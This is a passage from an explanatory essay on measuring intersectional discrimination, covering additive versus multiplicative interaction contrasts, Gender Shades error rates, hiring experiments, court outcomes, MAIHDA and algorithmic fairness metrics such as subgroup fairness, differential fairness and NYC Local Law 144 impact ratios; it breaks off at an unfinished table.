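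Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to use differences or ratios, because they want to know whether two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, cause disease together. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favors differences, partly because they fit a model of causes that produce disease only in combination and partly because they show how much disease could be prevented. Whitcomb and Naimi suggest that ratios may be popular partly because many older studies compared people who had a disease with people who did not.

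Ratios make more sense when biases act one after another. Suppose a recruiter forwards Black applicants at 80% of the rate for white applicants, regardless of sex, and a manager then calls back women at 80% of the rate for men, regardless of race. If white men have a callback rate of 50%, white women and Black men have a rate of 40%, and Black women have a rate of 32%. Neither step adds a penalty specific to Black women, but subtracting the two 10-point gaps from 50% predicts a rate of 30%, so they seem to do two points better than expected. *Annual Research Review* recommends multiplication for developmental disorders because an early risk creates a vulnerable group on which later influences act, although it accepts differences for public health.

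An auditor who wants to know how many people a system harms should use differences in rates, and one who wants to know how the harm comes about should pick the scale that matches that process. Both should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates so that others can repeat the calculation on another scale.

### A penalty on Black women alone

In the example with rates of 50, 50, 50 and 30, the harm looks purely intersectional, because employers call back Black men and white women at the same rate as white men. If the four groups are the same size, a single-axis analysis would still show a ten-point race gap (50% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants) and a ten-point sex gap (50% for men and 40% for women). Both gaps are due entirely to the lower rate for Black women.

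Whether race has an effect here depends on how the analyst codes the categories. One method measures effects relative to white men and gives zero for race, zero for sex and −20 for the interaction. The other averages over everyone and gives ten points for race, ten for sex and an interaction spread across all four groups. White men and Black women are each five points below what the averages predict, while white women and Black men are each five points above. Both methods describe the same four numbers and give an interaction contrast of −20.

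*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses the averaging method to divide the variation in an algorithm's output among its inputs. In this example, its formula assigns a third of the variation to race, a third to sex and a third to the two jointly. The paper also gives an example with no main effects, in which the output is one input multiplied by another. The main effects disappear if each input averages zero, as when an analyst codes the categories −1 and +1. If the codes are 0 and 1, the product is nonzero only for people coded 1 on both inputs, and the main effects return.

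In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera call discrimination intersectional only when race and sex interact and the overall gaps by race and by sex are both zero. With groups of equal size, this can happen only if Black women have the same outcome as white men, for instance 40% for both, with 50% for Black men and white women. They would classify a penalty on Black women alone as "compounded" discrimination, a mixture of separate and joint effects, instead of intersectional. That is a strange result for a definition meant to capture Crenshaw's idea, because the case it excludes is much closer to the cushion room at General Motors than the one it accepts.

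### Gender Shades

The figures in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of how software treats combined groups, illustrate most of these points. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled photographed faces as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then divided into lighter and darker.

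The first four columns below are their error rates. The predictions for darker-skinned women follow from the other three groups.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Sum predicts | Contrast | Product predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% | +13.1 | Undefined |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 5.9% | +28.6 | 5.3% |
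| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 18.8% | +15.9 | 284% |

All three programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than the sum predicts, but their results differ when the effects are multiplied instead of added. Face++'s error rate is still more than six times the prediction. Microsoft has no prediction because the calculation would divide by zero. IBM's error rate falls far short of the product because darker skin multiplied men's error rate by 40 and women's by only about five.

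An error rate of 284% is impossible, and the prediction depends on very few photographs. IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men is about one mistake in 385 portraits. With ten mistakes, multiplication would have predicted about 33% for darker women, and IBM's actual rate of 34.7% would have exceeded that. Counting correct answers instead of errors also reverses the result. IBM's program was right about 88.0% of darker men, 92.9% of lighter women and 99.7% of lighter men, so multiplication predicts 82.0% for darker women. The program was right about 65.3% of them, which is worse than predicted.

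Face++ is nearly a case in which only one group, darker women, is penalized. Its program did no worse on darker men than on lighter men, yet its overall error rate was 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin. Anyone who saw only those totals would have concluded that it had trouble with dark skin in general.

The African portraits were generally of lower quality, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and members of varied skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This makes poor photographs an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that skin color itself caused the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) reports tests that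 altered the skin tone in photographs, and concludes that skin tone was not the cause of the gap. Cropping out the hair suggested that hair length was not the cause either, while makeup on the lips and eyes strongly predicted that a program would label a face female.

The 2017 figures are out of date, because by August 2018 all three companies had released new versions whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. When Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran Microsoft's program on the same portraits for *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, it misclassified 4.1% of darker-skinned women and 6.6% of darker-skinned men, and the contrast had become negative, at −3.2. But they warned that companies might in effect have trained their programs on these portraits after the publicity.

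Qiu and colleagues also used a large collection of police-style photographs of African American and white people. Their error counts give these results for Black women:

| | Actual error rate | Sum predicts | Product predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.7% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Open-source program | 17.2% | 8.7% | 17.3% |

Each program made about twice as many errors as the sum predicts and slightly fewer than the product predicts. Someone who counts misclassified women would therefore report a large interaction in all three programs, while someone who thinks of race and sex as each multiplying the risk of an error would find little interaction.

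### Harms that differ in kind

If researchers measure only one outcome, a combined group can only do better or worse than predicted. To represent a difference in kind, they need to measure several outcomes at once, so that a departure from the sum has a direction as well as a size.

Rahul and colleagues give the example of a language model that rates described people on anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, being a woman raises the anxiety rating by three points, and being Muslim raises the depression rating by four. Adding these effects predicts that a Muslim woman will be rated three points higher on anxiety and four points higher on depression. If the model instead rates her 4.5 and 6 points higher, both effects are 50% larger than predicted, which is a difference in amount. If it also rates her two points higher on hostility, which neither being a woman nor being Muslim affects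 on its own, then on a graph with an axis for each trait, her ratings have moved in a direction that neither category produces.

Rahul and colleagues describe a departure at a right angle to the sum of the two effects as the combination doing "something neither part does". That description is too generous when there are only two outcomes. Moving the Muslim woman from 3 and 4 to 1.8 and 4.9 is a shift at a right angle, but it only lowers anxiety and raises depression, and the separate categories already affect both. A stricter test is whether any mixture of the two separate effects could produce the departure. No mixture of anxiety and depression produces hostility. The two tests usually give similar answers when there are many outcomes, because the mixtures of two effects form a plane and most directions point largely out of it. The distance from the additive prediction alone does not distinguish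 a shift in amount from a shift in kind of the same length.

Measuring several outcomes separately can also reveal differences that a total hides. In the earlier example of white wives without paid work and Black women in domestic service, the sex gap in income was the same for both races, so the interaction was zero. Separate figures for hours worked and hourly pay would show the sex gap mainly in hours among white people and mainly in pay among Black people, so the interaction would be large on both measures.

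The method still depends on researchers choosing the right outcomes to measure. For instance, they would find a husband's threats to have his wife deported only if they asked about such threats in a survey.

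## How often combined groups depart from the sum in studies of people

Hiring experiments offer the cleanest test for interactions, because researchers can invent applicants with every combination of traits and assign them to employers at random. Evidence from lawsuits and health surveys covers more of people's lives but is harder to interpret.

### Hiring experiments that vary ethnicity and sex

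Di Stasio and Larsen (2020), in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace*, used an experiment in which researchers sent more than 19,000 fictitious applications to employers in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Each employer received one application, from a qualified applicant in their twenties. The name, cover letter and language skills indicated where the applicant's family came from, and in three of the countries a photograph did too. The researchers varied sex independently of origin, so the applications covered every combination of the two. "Minority" in the table covers all applicants of foreign origin, including white ones.

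| Job | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 34% | 39% | 26% | 28% | −3 |
| Receptionist | 26% | 41% | 23% | 27% | −11 |
| Store assistant | 15% | 29% | 14% | 18% | −10 |
| Payroll clerk | 16% | 28% | 13% | 17% | −8 |
| Hairdresser | 39% | 41% | 31% | 29% | −4 |
| Software developer | 56% | 61% | 51% | 52% | −4 |
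| Sales representative | 30% | 35% | 23% | 27% | −1 |
| Skilled trades | 60% | 49% | 44% | 35% | +2 |
| Cook | 45% | 43% | 31% | 32% | +3 |

Across all jobs, minority women's callback rate was three percentage points below the additive prediction of 31%. Di Stasio and Larsen found no statistically significant interaction between sex and membership of any minority group, so the difference could be due to chance.

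For receptionists, by contrast, adding the effects of gender and minority status predicts a callback rate of 38% for minority women, but the actual rate was 27%. Employers preferred women for this job, by 15 points among majority applicants but by only four among minority applicants.

The small overall contrast also averages over interactions that run in opposite directions. Di Stasio and Larsen's model lets the penalty for each minority group vary with the share of women in an occupation. In the skilled trades, where about 3% of workers are women, their estimates imply that the callback rate was 23 points lower for Black men than for majority men, and 12 points lower for Black women than for majority women. In hairdressing, where 88% of workers are women, the gap was only four points for Black men but 11 for Black women. The contrast for Black women therefore goes from about +12 in the skilled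 trades to about −6 in hairdressing, and is close to zero when averaged over all jobs.

These estimates assume that the penalty changes linearly, and the experiment included few male-dominated jobs. Di Stasio and Larsen suggest that employers may find Black and Middle Eastern men threatening when a job draws attention to masculinity, but did not measure employers' beliefs. Their results count against the subordinate male target hypothesis as a general rule, though minority men may still be the main targets in some occupations.

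American experiments show a similar pattern. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 of them, covering 243,202 applications. Men's callback rate was about 0.97 times women's among white applicants and 1.01 times women's among Black applicants, and neither figure differed reliably from 1. So there was no sign of an overall interaction on the ratio scale. But in occupations with many women, white women did better than white men, while Black women had no such advantage over Black men. This difference was statistically significant, although Park and Oh warn that the estimates for Black applicants are too imprecise for firm conclusions.

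In *Missing Results of Discrimination*, Gaddis, Quadlin and colleagues reviewed 52 experiments with nearly 330,000 tests. In rental housing, compared with white men, Black men did worse, white women did better, and Black women did about the same. Adding separate effects of race and gender could produce this pattern without any interaction. For example, if being Black lowers a result by ten points and being a woman raises it by ten, Black women will end up level with white men.

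*Different names, different discrimination?* reports an interaction between gender and ethnicity in rentals. Realtors treated women with Moroccan names better than men with Moroccan names, but the paper found no such advantage for women with Polish names. The departure from the sum here favors women of the more stigmatized minority.

### Two penalties that cancel out

In all of these experiments, two categories that each hurt an applicant alone still hurt in combination. The sociologist David Pedulla found an exception. According to The Society Pages, 231 white Americans from a national probability sample read a job description for an assistant store manager and the résumé of a male applicant whose name suggested his race, then proposed a starting salary.

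*When Stereotypes Cancel Each Other Out* (Pacific Standard, 2014) reports that respondents recommended $6,014 less for gay white men than for straight white men, but over $6,000 more for gay Black men than for straight Black men. The contrast, the second gap minus the first, is more than $12,000. This is a crossover interaction, so it does not depend on the choice of scale.

Princeton University's *Negative stereotypes can cancel each other out on résumés* (2014) also reports that gay Black men's recommended salaries were on par with those of straight white men. Respondents saw gay Black men as less threatening than straight Black men, which partly explained the difference in their recommended salaries. This supports the idea that stereotypes of Black men and of gay men can offset each other.

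The experiment was small. If Pedulla divided the respondents evenly, fewer than sixty people saw each kind of applicant. The respondents were also not hiring anyone, and people may answer differently when they will have to work with the person they choose. For example, students in an American web experiment rated women in headscarves the most employable of any group, but employers in Germany reacted very differently.

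### An experiment with one combination missing

Weichselbaumer (2020), in *Multiple Discrimination against Female Immigrants Wearing Headscarves*, tested how German employers respond to Turkish women with and without a headscarf. An earlier discussion paper, *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves* (2016), describes the design in detail. German job applications normally include a photograph, so Weichselbaumer could use pictures of the same woman and change only her name and whether she wore a headscarf. Weichselbaumer applied for 1,474 office jobs, each at a different company. All versions of the applicant had gone to school and trained in Germany.

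Employers responded positively to 18.8% of applications from "Sandra Bauer" and 13.5% of those from "Meryem Öztürk" without a headscarf. The rate fell to 4.2% when Öztürk wore a headscarf, so she had to send about 4.5 times as many applications as Bauer to get the same number of positive responses.

This is strong evidence of discrimination, but it does not show an interaction between ethnicity and the headscarf, because Weichselbaumer never sent out an application from Sandra Bauer in a headscarf. If *h* is the callback rate she would have received, then:

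contrast = 4.2 − 13.5 − *h* + 18.8 = 9.5 − *h*

If employers had called back 9.5% of these applications, Öztürk's callback rate with a headscarf would match the rate predicted by adding the two penalties. At 15%, her rate would be 5.5 percentage points lower than predicted, and at 4% it would be 5.5 points higher. If the penalties are multiplied instead of added, her rate would match the prediction at about 5.8%.

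Weichselbaumer did not send an application from Bauer in a headscarf. She explains in a footnote that few German women without a migrant background wear one, so their chances matter little in practice. That was reasonable for a study of how employers treat Turkish women. The results would also have been hard to interpret, because employers would probably have taken Bauer for a convert to Islam and might have reacted to her conversion, which a headscarf doesn't suggest in Öztürk's case.

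Kanubala and Valera nevertheless cite this experiment as an example of discrimination that only the "inseparable interaction" of ethnicity and religion can explain. The figures cannot support that reading, because the applicant did about five points worse with a Turkish name even without a headscarf, although some employers may have guessed her religion from her name. The experiment also included no men, so it cannot show whether a Turkish name hurts women more than men.

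### Discrimination suits in American courts

Crenshaw's original argument concerned plaintiffs, and *Multiple Disadvantages* (Best, Edelman and colleagues, 2011) tested it on a random sample of 1,014 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. In 178 of these cases, the plaintiff alleged discrimination on more than one of four grounds: race, sex, age and national origin. These plaintiffs won outright 15% of the time, compared with 30% for other plaintiffs. After adjusting for other features of the cases, Best and colleagues estimated win rates of 13% for plaintiffs with combined claims and 28% for those who alleged a single kind of discrimination.

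Two comparisons make it less plausible that plaintiffs who combined grounds did worse because their cases were weak. People with weak cases may allege everything they can think of, which one federal judge described as "throwing spaghetti at the wall to see what sticks". But plaintiffs who added a different sort of allegation, such as retaliation, to a claim of race discrimination did only slightly worse than those with a single claim. Suing over several actions by the employer also made much less difference than combining grounds. Best and colleagues acknowledge, however, that written opinions are not enough to establish how strong the cases were.

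They also found evidence of how combined claims fail. Some plaintiffs sue under both Title VII and Section 1981, an older statute that covers race but not sex. Among plaintiffs who alleged one kind of discrimination, those who used both statutes had an estimated 37% chance of winning, compared with 30% for the rest. Among plaintiffs with combined claims, the estimated chance was 10% for those who used both statutes and 19% for the rest. One explanation is that a judge who rejects the race claim under Section 1981 may then remove race from the Title VII claim too, which is the kind of single-axis analysis Crenshaw criticized.

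However, a combined claim need not allege a non-additive harm. Best and colleagues counted any case that alleged both race and sex discrimination, so their total can include women who said an employer had discriminated against them once for being Black and again for being women. Their result shows that courts were less receptive to combined claims, but it does not measure how often employers' discrimination exceeded the sum of the two kinds.

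The researchers also compared plaintiffs by race and sex, which allows a calculation of the contrast.

| Plaintiffs who won outright | White men | White women | Nonwhite men | Nonwhite women | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 36% | 35% | 17% | 13% | −3 |
| Adjusted estimate | 31% | 38% | 15% | 11% | −11 |

Best and colleagues report an interaction that was statistically significant after adjustment, but only borderline significant when they also accounted for the type of claim. This evidence is much weaker than their evidence about combined claims. The opinions did not identify a single race for 60% of the plaintiffs. Only 20 women in the sample were known to be white, and seven of them won. If one of those seven had lost, the unadjusted contrast would have been about +2 instead of −3.

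### MAIHDA

Two categories with two values each produce four groups, which researchers can examine individually. Health researchers often want to combine sex, ethnicity, income, education and other categories, which can produce dozens or hundreds of groups. Many of these researchers use a statistical model called MAIHDA ("multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy").

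They begin by sorting people into every combination of the categories and fitting a model that knows only which group each person belongs to:

outcome = overall average + group's difference + individual's difference

If the outcome is blood pressure, the group's difference is the gap between its average and the overall average, and the individual's difference is the gap between a person's blood pressure and their group's average. The model estimates how much of the total variance is between groups. "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's group predicts their outcome, and does not refer to unfair treatment.

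Next, researchers add the main effects of sex, ethnicity and the other categories. The group's difference then measures how far it departs from the additive prediction. If the variance between groups falls from 10 to 1, the additive effects have explained 90% of it, and researchers read the remaining 10% as interaction. The model pulls estimates for small groups toward the additive prediction, because averages based on few people are unreliable. This makes false findings of interaction less likely, but it can also hide a real one.

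*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports that additive effects account for most of the variance between groups in studies using MAIHDA, and that opinions in US surveys are also close to additive.

Researchers disagree about what a small remainder shows. The European callback rates suggest caution about taking it as evidence that interactions hardly matter. Four groups are too few for a proper MAIHDA, but the variance between them can be divided in the same way if the groups are treated as equal in size. Across all jobs, additive effects explain about 98% of that variance. For receptionists they explain about 84%, even though minority women's callback rate was 11 percentage points below the additive prediction.

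Part of the reason is that variance uses squared differences, which makes small departures look even smaller. If 4% of the variance between groups remains, the typical departure from the additive prediction is a fifth as large as the typical difference between groups, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. If 10% remains, the typical departure is nearly a third as large.

The main effects can also absorb an interaction, as in the earlier example where employers penalized only Black women. Publishing only the percentage of between-group variance due to interactions can hide a large departure in one group, because the percentage averages over all the groups. Suppose there are 72 groups whose averages typically differ by five points, and one group is ten points below its additive prediction while the others match theirs. That group's departure would make up only about 5% of the variance between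 groups.

If most combined groups suffered large harms beyond the sum, the additive model would fit badly and leave a large remainder. The small remainder is therefore good evidence that large departures are not the norm for the outcomes and categories researchers have studied, at least on the scale they chose, but it is weak evidence about any particular group.

The share of variance between groups measures how well a person's group predicts that person's outcome. In the European experiment, only about 1% of the variance in callbacks was between the four groups. An applicant's ethnicity and sex would therefore barely help predict whether a particular employer would call, but minority applicants still had to send noticeably more applications for each reply.

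### What additive results mean for the theory

Crenshaw's remark that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum" does not hold as a rule for measured outcomes. Gay Black men did better than the sum in Pedulla's experiment, and minority women were close to it in most of the jobs Di Stasio and Larsen studied. Crenshaw's more careful account of four forms of discrimination fits these results much better. Researchers choose which categories to combine and which jobs to study, and nobody has tested a representative sample of situations, so the available evidence cannot show what proportion of harms exceed the sum.

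The European and American experiments suggest a better prediction than a general double penalty. In both, women from the majority group gained from applying for jobs that employers associate with women, but some minority women did not. Researchers could test this pattern by predicting it in advance for a new occupation or country.

Additive results also do not justify looking at one category at a time. In the skilled trades, the callback rate was 60% for majority men and 35% for minority women. The contrast was only +2, so two separate penalties explain almost the whole gap. But that 25-point gap was larger than either the average ethnic gap of 15 points or the average sex gap of 10, so measuring only one of them would understate how far behind minority women were. If employers in these trades stopped discriminating by sex but changed nothing else, minority women would still be about 15 points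 behind the majority.

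## Fairness metrics for combined groups and what they can detect

An auditor who tests software separately by race and by sex can miss harm to a combined group. Computer scientists have proposed several fairness metrics for testing whether combined groups get equal treatment. It is much harder to tell from these metrics whether a difference comes from an interaction or from two separate biases.

### Fairness gerrymandering

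In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, that approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses every white man and every Black woman. If the four groups are the same size, it approves half of the people of each sex and half of the people of each race. It therefore passes a test by race and a test by sex, although it refuses every Black woman. The interaction contrast is 0 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −200 points, the most extreme value possible.

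Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. The example is artificial, but they found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

Testing every combined group is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 full combinations. A classifier that makes mistakes also cannot treat every conceivable group equally, because it is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as race, sex and age.

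Finding the worst-treated group can be hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that the task is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, roughly that of predicting the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes when no rule fits perfectly. No efficient method is likely to solve every case of that problem, but ordinary learning methods often do well in practice. The researchers used these methods to train classifiers on crime data with 18 protected attributes. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates (the share of actual negatives wrongly labeled positive) across a very large set of groups.

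### Subgroup fairness

The metric that Kearns and colleagues propose is subgroup fairness. For each group *g*, an auditor calculates

score(*g*) = |P(approved) − P(approved | *g*)| × P(*g*)

The first part is the distance between the group's approval rate and the overall rate, and P(*g*) is the group's share of the population. The system's score is the highest score of any group, and the system passes if this score is no higher than a chosen limit, γ.

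Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to weighting the score by group size. In their example, a system approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the score is 0.175. If it is 1%, the score falls to about 0.007, although its members are treated just as badly.

In late 1973, Black women were about 1.8% of the employees at the General Motors plant. If a system approved half of all applicants but refused every member of a group that size, the group's score would be 0.009 (0.018 × 0.5), and the system could pass with a limit of 0.01.

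Kearns and colleagues weight by group size because an auditor usually sees only a sample, in which a tiny group's approval rate may be far from its true rate. The weighting lets them guarantee that a system that does well on a large enough sample will also do well on the population. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the weight would lose this guarantee. They still reject the weighted metric as a definition of intersectional fairness, because it gives the least protection to the minorities that discrimination often harms most.

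### Differential fairness and worst-case ratios

Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness instead. It requires that for every outcome *y* and every pair of combined groups *i* and *j*,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(*y* | *i*) / P(*y* | *j*) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the system's score. If all groups have the same rates, ε is 0. In the example with approval rates of 80% and 10%, ε is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08, regardless of the minority's size.

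The metric covers refusals as well as approvals. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the approval rates are close, with a ratio of 0.95, but the bank refuses the second group twice as often, so ε is about 0.69.

Limiting the differences between combined groups also limits the differences between the larger groups they form. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and other women, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The same applies to men, so if approval rates differ little across all the combined groups, they also differ little between women and men. But a small difference between women and men does not guarantee small differences between the combined groups, as the gerrymandered classifier shows.

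A simpler metric is the worst-case ratio, which divides the lowest approval rate of any combined group by the highest. A ratio of 1 means that every group is approved at the same rate. Fiddler AI's *Measuring Intersectional Fairness* links this kind of comparison to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members.

These metrics count any difference in approval rates as unfair, even when one group is better qualified on average. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in qualifications often result from unfair treatment earlier in life. Their example is college admissions, where poverty and racism can lower the grades of capable students. The argument is strongest when a college is deciding whom to give an opportunity. It is weaker for a medical test, where patients need a correct diagnosis and equalizing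 the rates of positive results could harm them. Foulds and colleagues accept that error rates are a better measure when the harm comes from wrong predictions.

### Selection-rate ratios and New York City's Local Law 144

American employers already use a version of the worst-case ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

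impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately excludes a group. Investigators usually also ask whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a differential fairness ε of about 0.22, counting only the favorable outcome.

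Whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule depends on which groups are compared. Suppose four groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% for white men, 50% for white women, 50% for Black men and 40% for Black women. The ratio of Black to white applicants' selection rates is 45/55, or 0.82, and so is the ratio of women's to men's, so both pass the 0.8 threshold. But the ratio of Black women's rate to white men's is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails. The race and sex penalties add up in this example, so separate tests by race and by sex can miss a group's disadvantage even when the two don't interact.

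New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias and to notify candidates. CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on July 5, 2023. Under the city's final rule, auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. Auditors could therefore leave out a group as small as the Black women at General Motors. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing one far below 0.8.

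The city has enforced the law weakly. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discussed its enforcement gaps. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

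The federal rule is less secure. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretation of the guidelines starting in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that such a plan does not itself change the law. New York State, by contrast, has written disparate impact explicitly into its human rights law, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026).

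### Identical scores for additive and non-additive harm

The table compares the system from the last example, here called A, with two others. All the groups are the same size.

| System | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast (points) | Worst-case ratio | ε | Subgroup fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.025 |
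| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.0375 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% | −20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.025 |

In system A, applying separate penalties for race and gender gives exactly Black women's rate, whether the penalties are added in percentage points or log-odds. In system B, only Black women face a penalty. The worst-case ratio and ε are the same for both systems because these metrics use only the highest and lowest rates.

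Subgroup fairness does not detect the interaction, even though it gives B a worse score than A. B scores worse because the approval rate for Black women is 15 points from the overall rate of 55%, while in A it is 10 points from the overall rate of 50%. System C has the same interaction contrast as B but the same subgroup fairness score as A.

Systems A and C have the same four rates, but those of white men and white women are swapped. Any metric computed from the rates without their group labels gives both systems the same score. An interaction depends on which group has which rate, so to find one, an auditor needs to know that Black women share a race with Black men and a sex with white women.

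The metrics are more informative when they show no difference between groups. If every combined group has the same approval rate *r*, the contrast, which is the sex gap among Black people minus the sex gap among white people, is *r* − *r* − *r* + *r* = 0. A multiplicative model also predicts *r* × *r* / *r* = *r*, so there is no interaction on that scale either. If no two groups differ by more than two points, the contrast cannot exceed four points in either direction. An auditor can therefore use these metrics to show that groups are nearly equal on the measured outcome, apart from uncertainty about small groups, but not to identify the source of a gap.

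### Kanubala and Valera's experiment

Kanubala and Valera tested this on five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, with gender and race assigned independently and at random. Each applicant had an education level, an income, savings, and a requested loan amount and repayment period. A formula combined the financial details into a score, and applicants whose score passed a cutoff got the loan. Three coefficients controlled how far gender, race, and the combination of the two moved the cutoff.

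| Dataset | Gender | Race | Combination | Total for Black women | Order of metric scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lowest |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | Second lowest |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Middle |
| Multiple (additive) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 | Second highest |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 | Highest |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the loan decisions: demographic disparity, "slift", "elift" and subgroup fairness. Demographic disparity is 1 minus the worst-case ratio. Slift compares the approval rates of every pair of groups, much like differential fairness, and elift compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its values across the five datasets ran from 0 to 1.

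The scores were generally higher for the additive dataset than for the intersectional one. Kanubala and Valera infer that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias and largely insensitive to interactions. They warn that auditors who rely on these metrics may underestimate harm to the most marginalized groups.

They then varied the strength of each kind of bias separately. All four metrics rose steadily when they increased the interaction and kept the separate effects at zero. The metrics also rose when they increased the separate effects and left out the interaction. So the same score can come from different kinds of bias, as Kanubala and Valera say, but the rise with the interaction alone contradicts the claim that the metrics barely respond to interactions.

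The comparison between datasets does not support that claim either, because Kanubala and Valera did not match the total amount of bias. The datasets would need equally large gaps in approval rates, which the coefficients do not guarantee. The coefficients move a cutoff, and the effect on approvals depends on how many applicants are close to it. The formulas also allow gender and race to affect education, income and the loan itself. The coefficients predict the scores in the table poorly, since the additive dataset scores higher than the intersectional one even though its coefficients for Black women add up to less. Kanubala and Valera also drew each dataset only once, so the order of the scores could partly reflect chance.

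Systems A and B have the same 20-point gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, which makes them a matched comparison. Demographic disparity and slift are equal for the two systems. Subgroup fairness is worse for B, the system with the interaction. Elift is also worse for B, because Black women's rate is 73% of the overall rate in B and 80% in A. None of the four metrics is worse for A, where the bias is additive.

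The intersectional dataset also does not meet Kanubala and Valera's own definition of intersectional discrimination. Their formula codes the categories as 0 and 1, so the interaction term changes the cutoff only for Black women. This change also creates overall gaps by race and by gender, so the dataset fits what they call compounded discrimination. Their additive dataset has a similar problem, because adding effects on a cutoff does not guarantee additive effects on approval rates.

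They also report that the metrics correctly gave near-zero scores to the dataset without bias. But the rescaling sets the lowest of the five values to zero, whatever it was, so this result shows only that the unbiased dataset scored lowest.

Kanubala and Valera trained a simple statistical classifier on three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest. It predicted the loan decisions with about 94% accuracy. They then applied eight metrics to its predictions, including some based on error rates. Two of the metrics, demographic disparity and the difference in false positive rates, were above zero even for the dataset without bias. For the additive and compounded datasets, most scores were higher than for the original decisions, and they take this as evidence that the classifier amplified the bias. Rescaled scores are weak evidence for this, because a higher score can reflect a change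 in the other datasets.

Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these metrics respond to both kinds of bias but do not distinguish between them. The arithmetic of systems A and C also shows this.

### When the source of a gap matters

A fairness metric does not need to separate additive harm from an interaction between race and gender to show that a system needs attention. In both system A and system B, Black women are approved for loans two thirds as often as white men. An applicant who is denied a loan is no better off if separate race and gender biases caused the denial than if an interaction did, and a regulator who waited for proof of an interaction would leave her without protection. Foulds and colleagues ask only that a definition of fairness protect every combined group, which does not require knowing why a group does badly.

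The source matters more once someone tries to fix the system. In both A and B, audits by race and by sex each find a ten-point gap. Suppose an engineer responds by raising approval rates by ten points for all Black applicants and by ten points for all women.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
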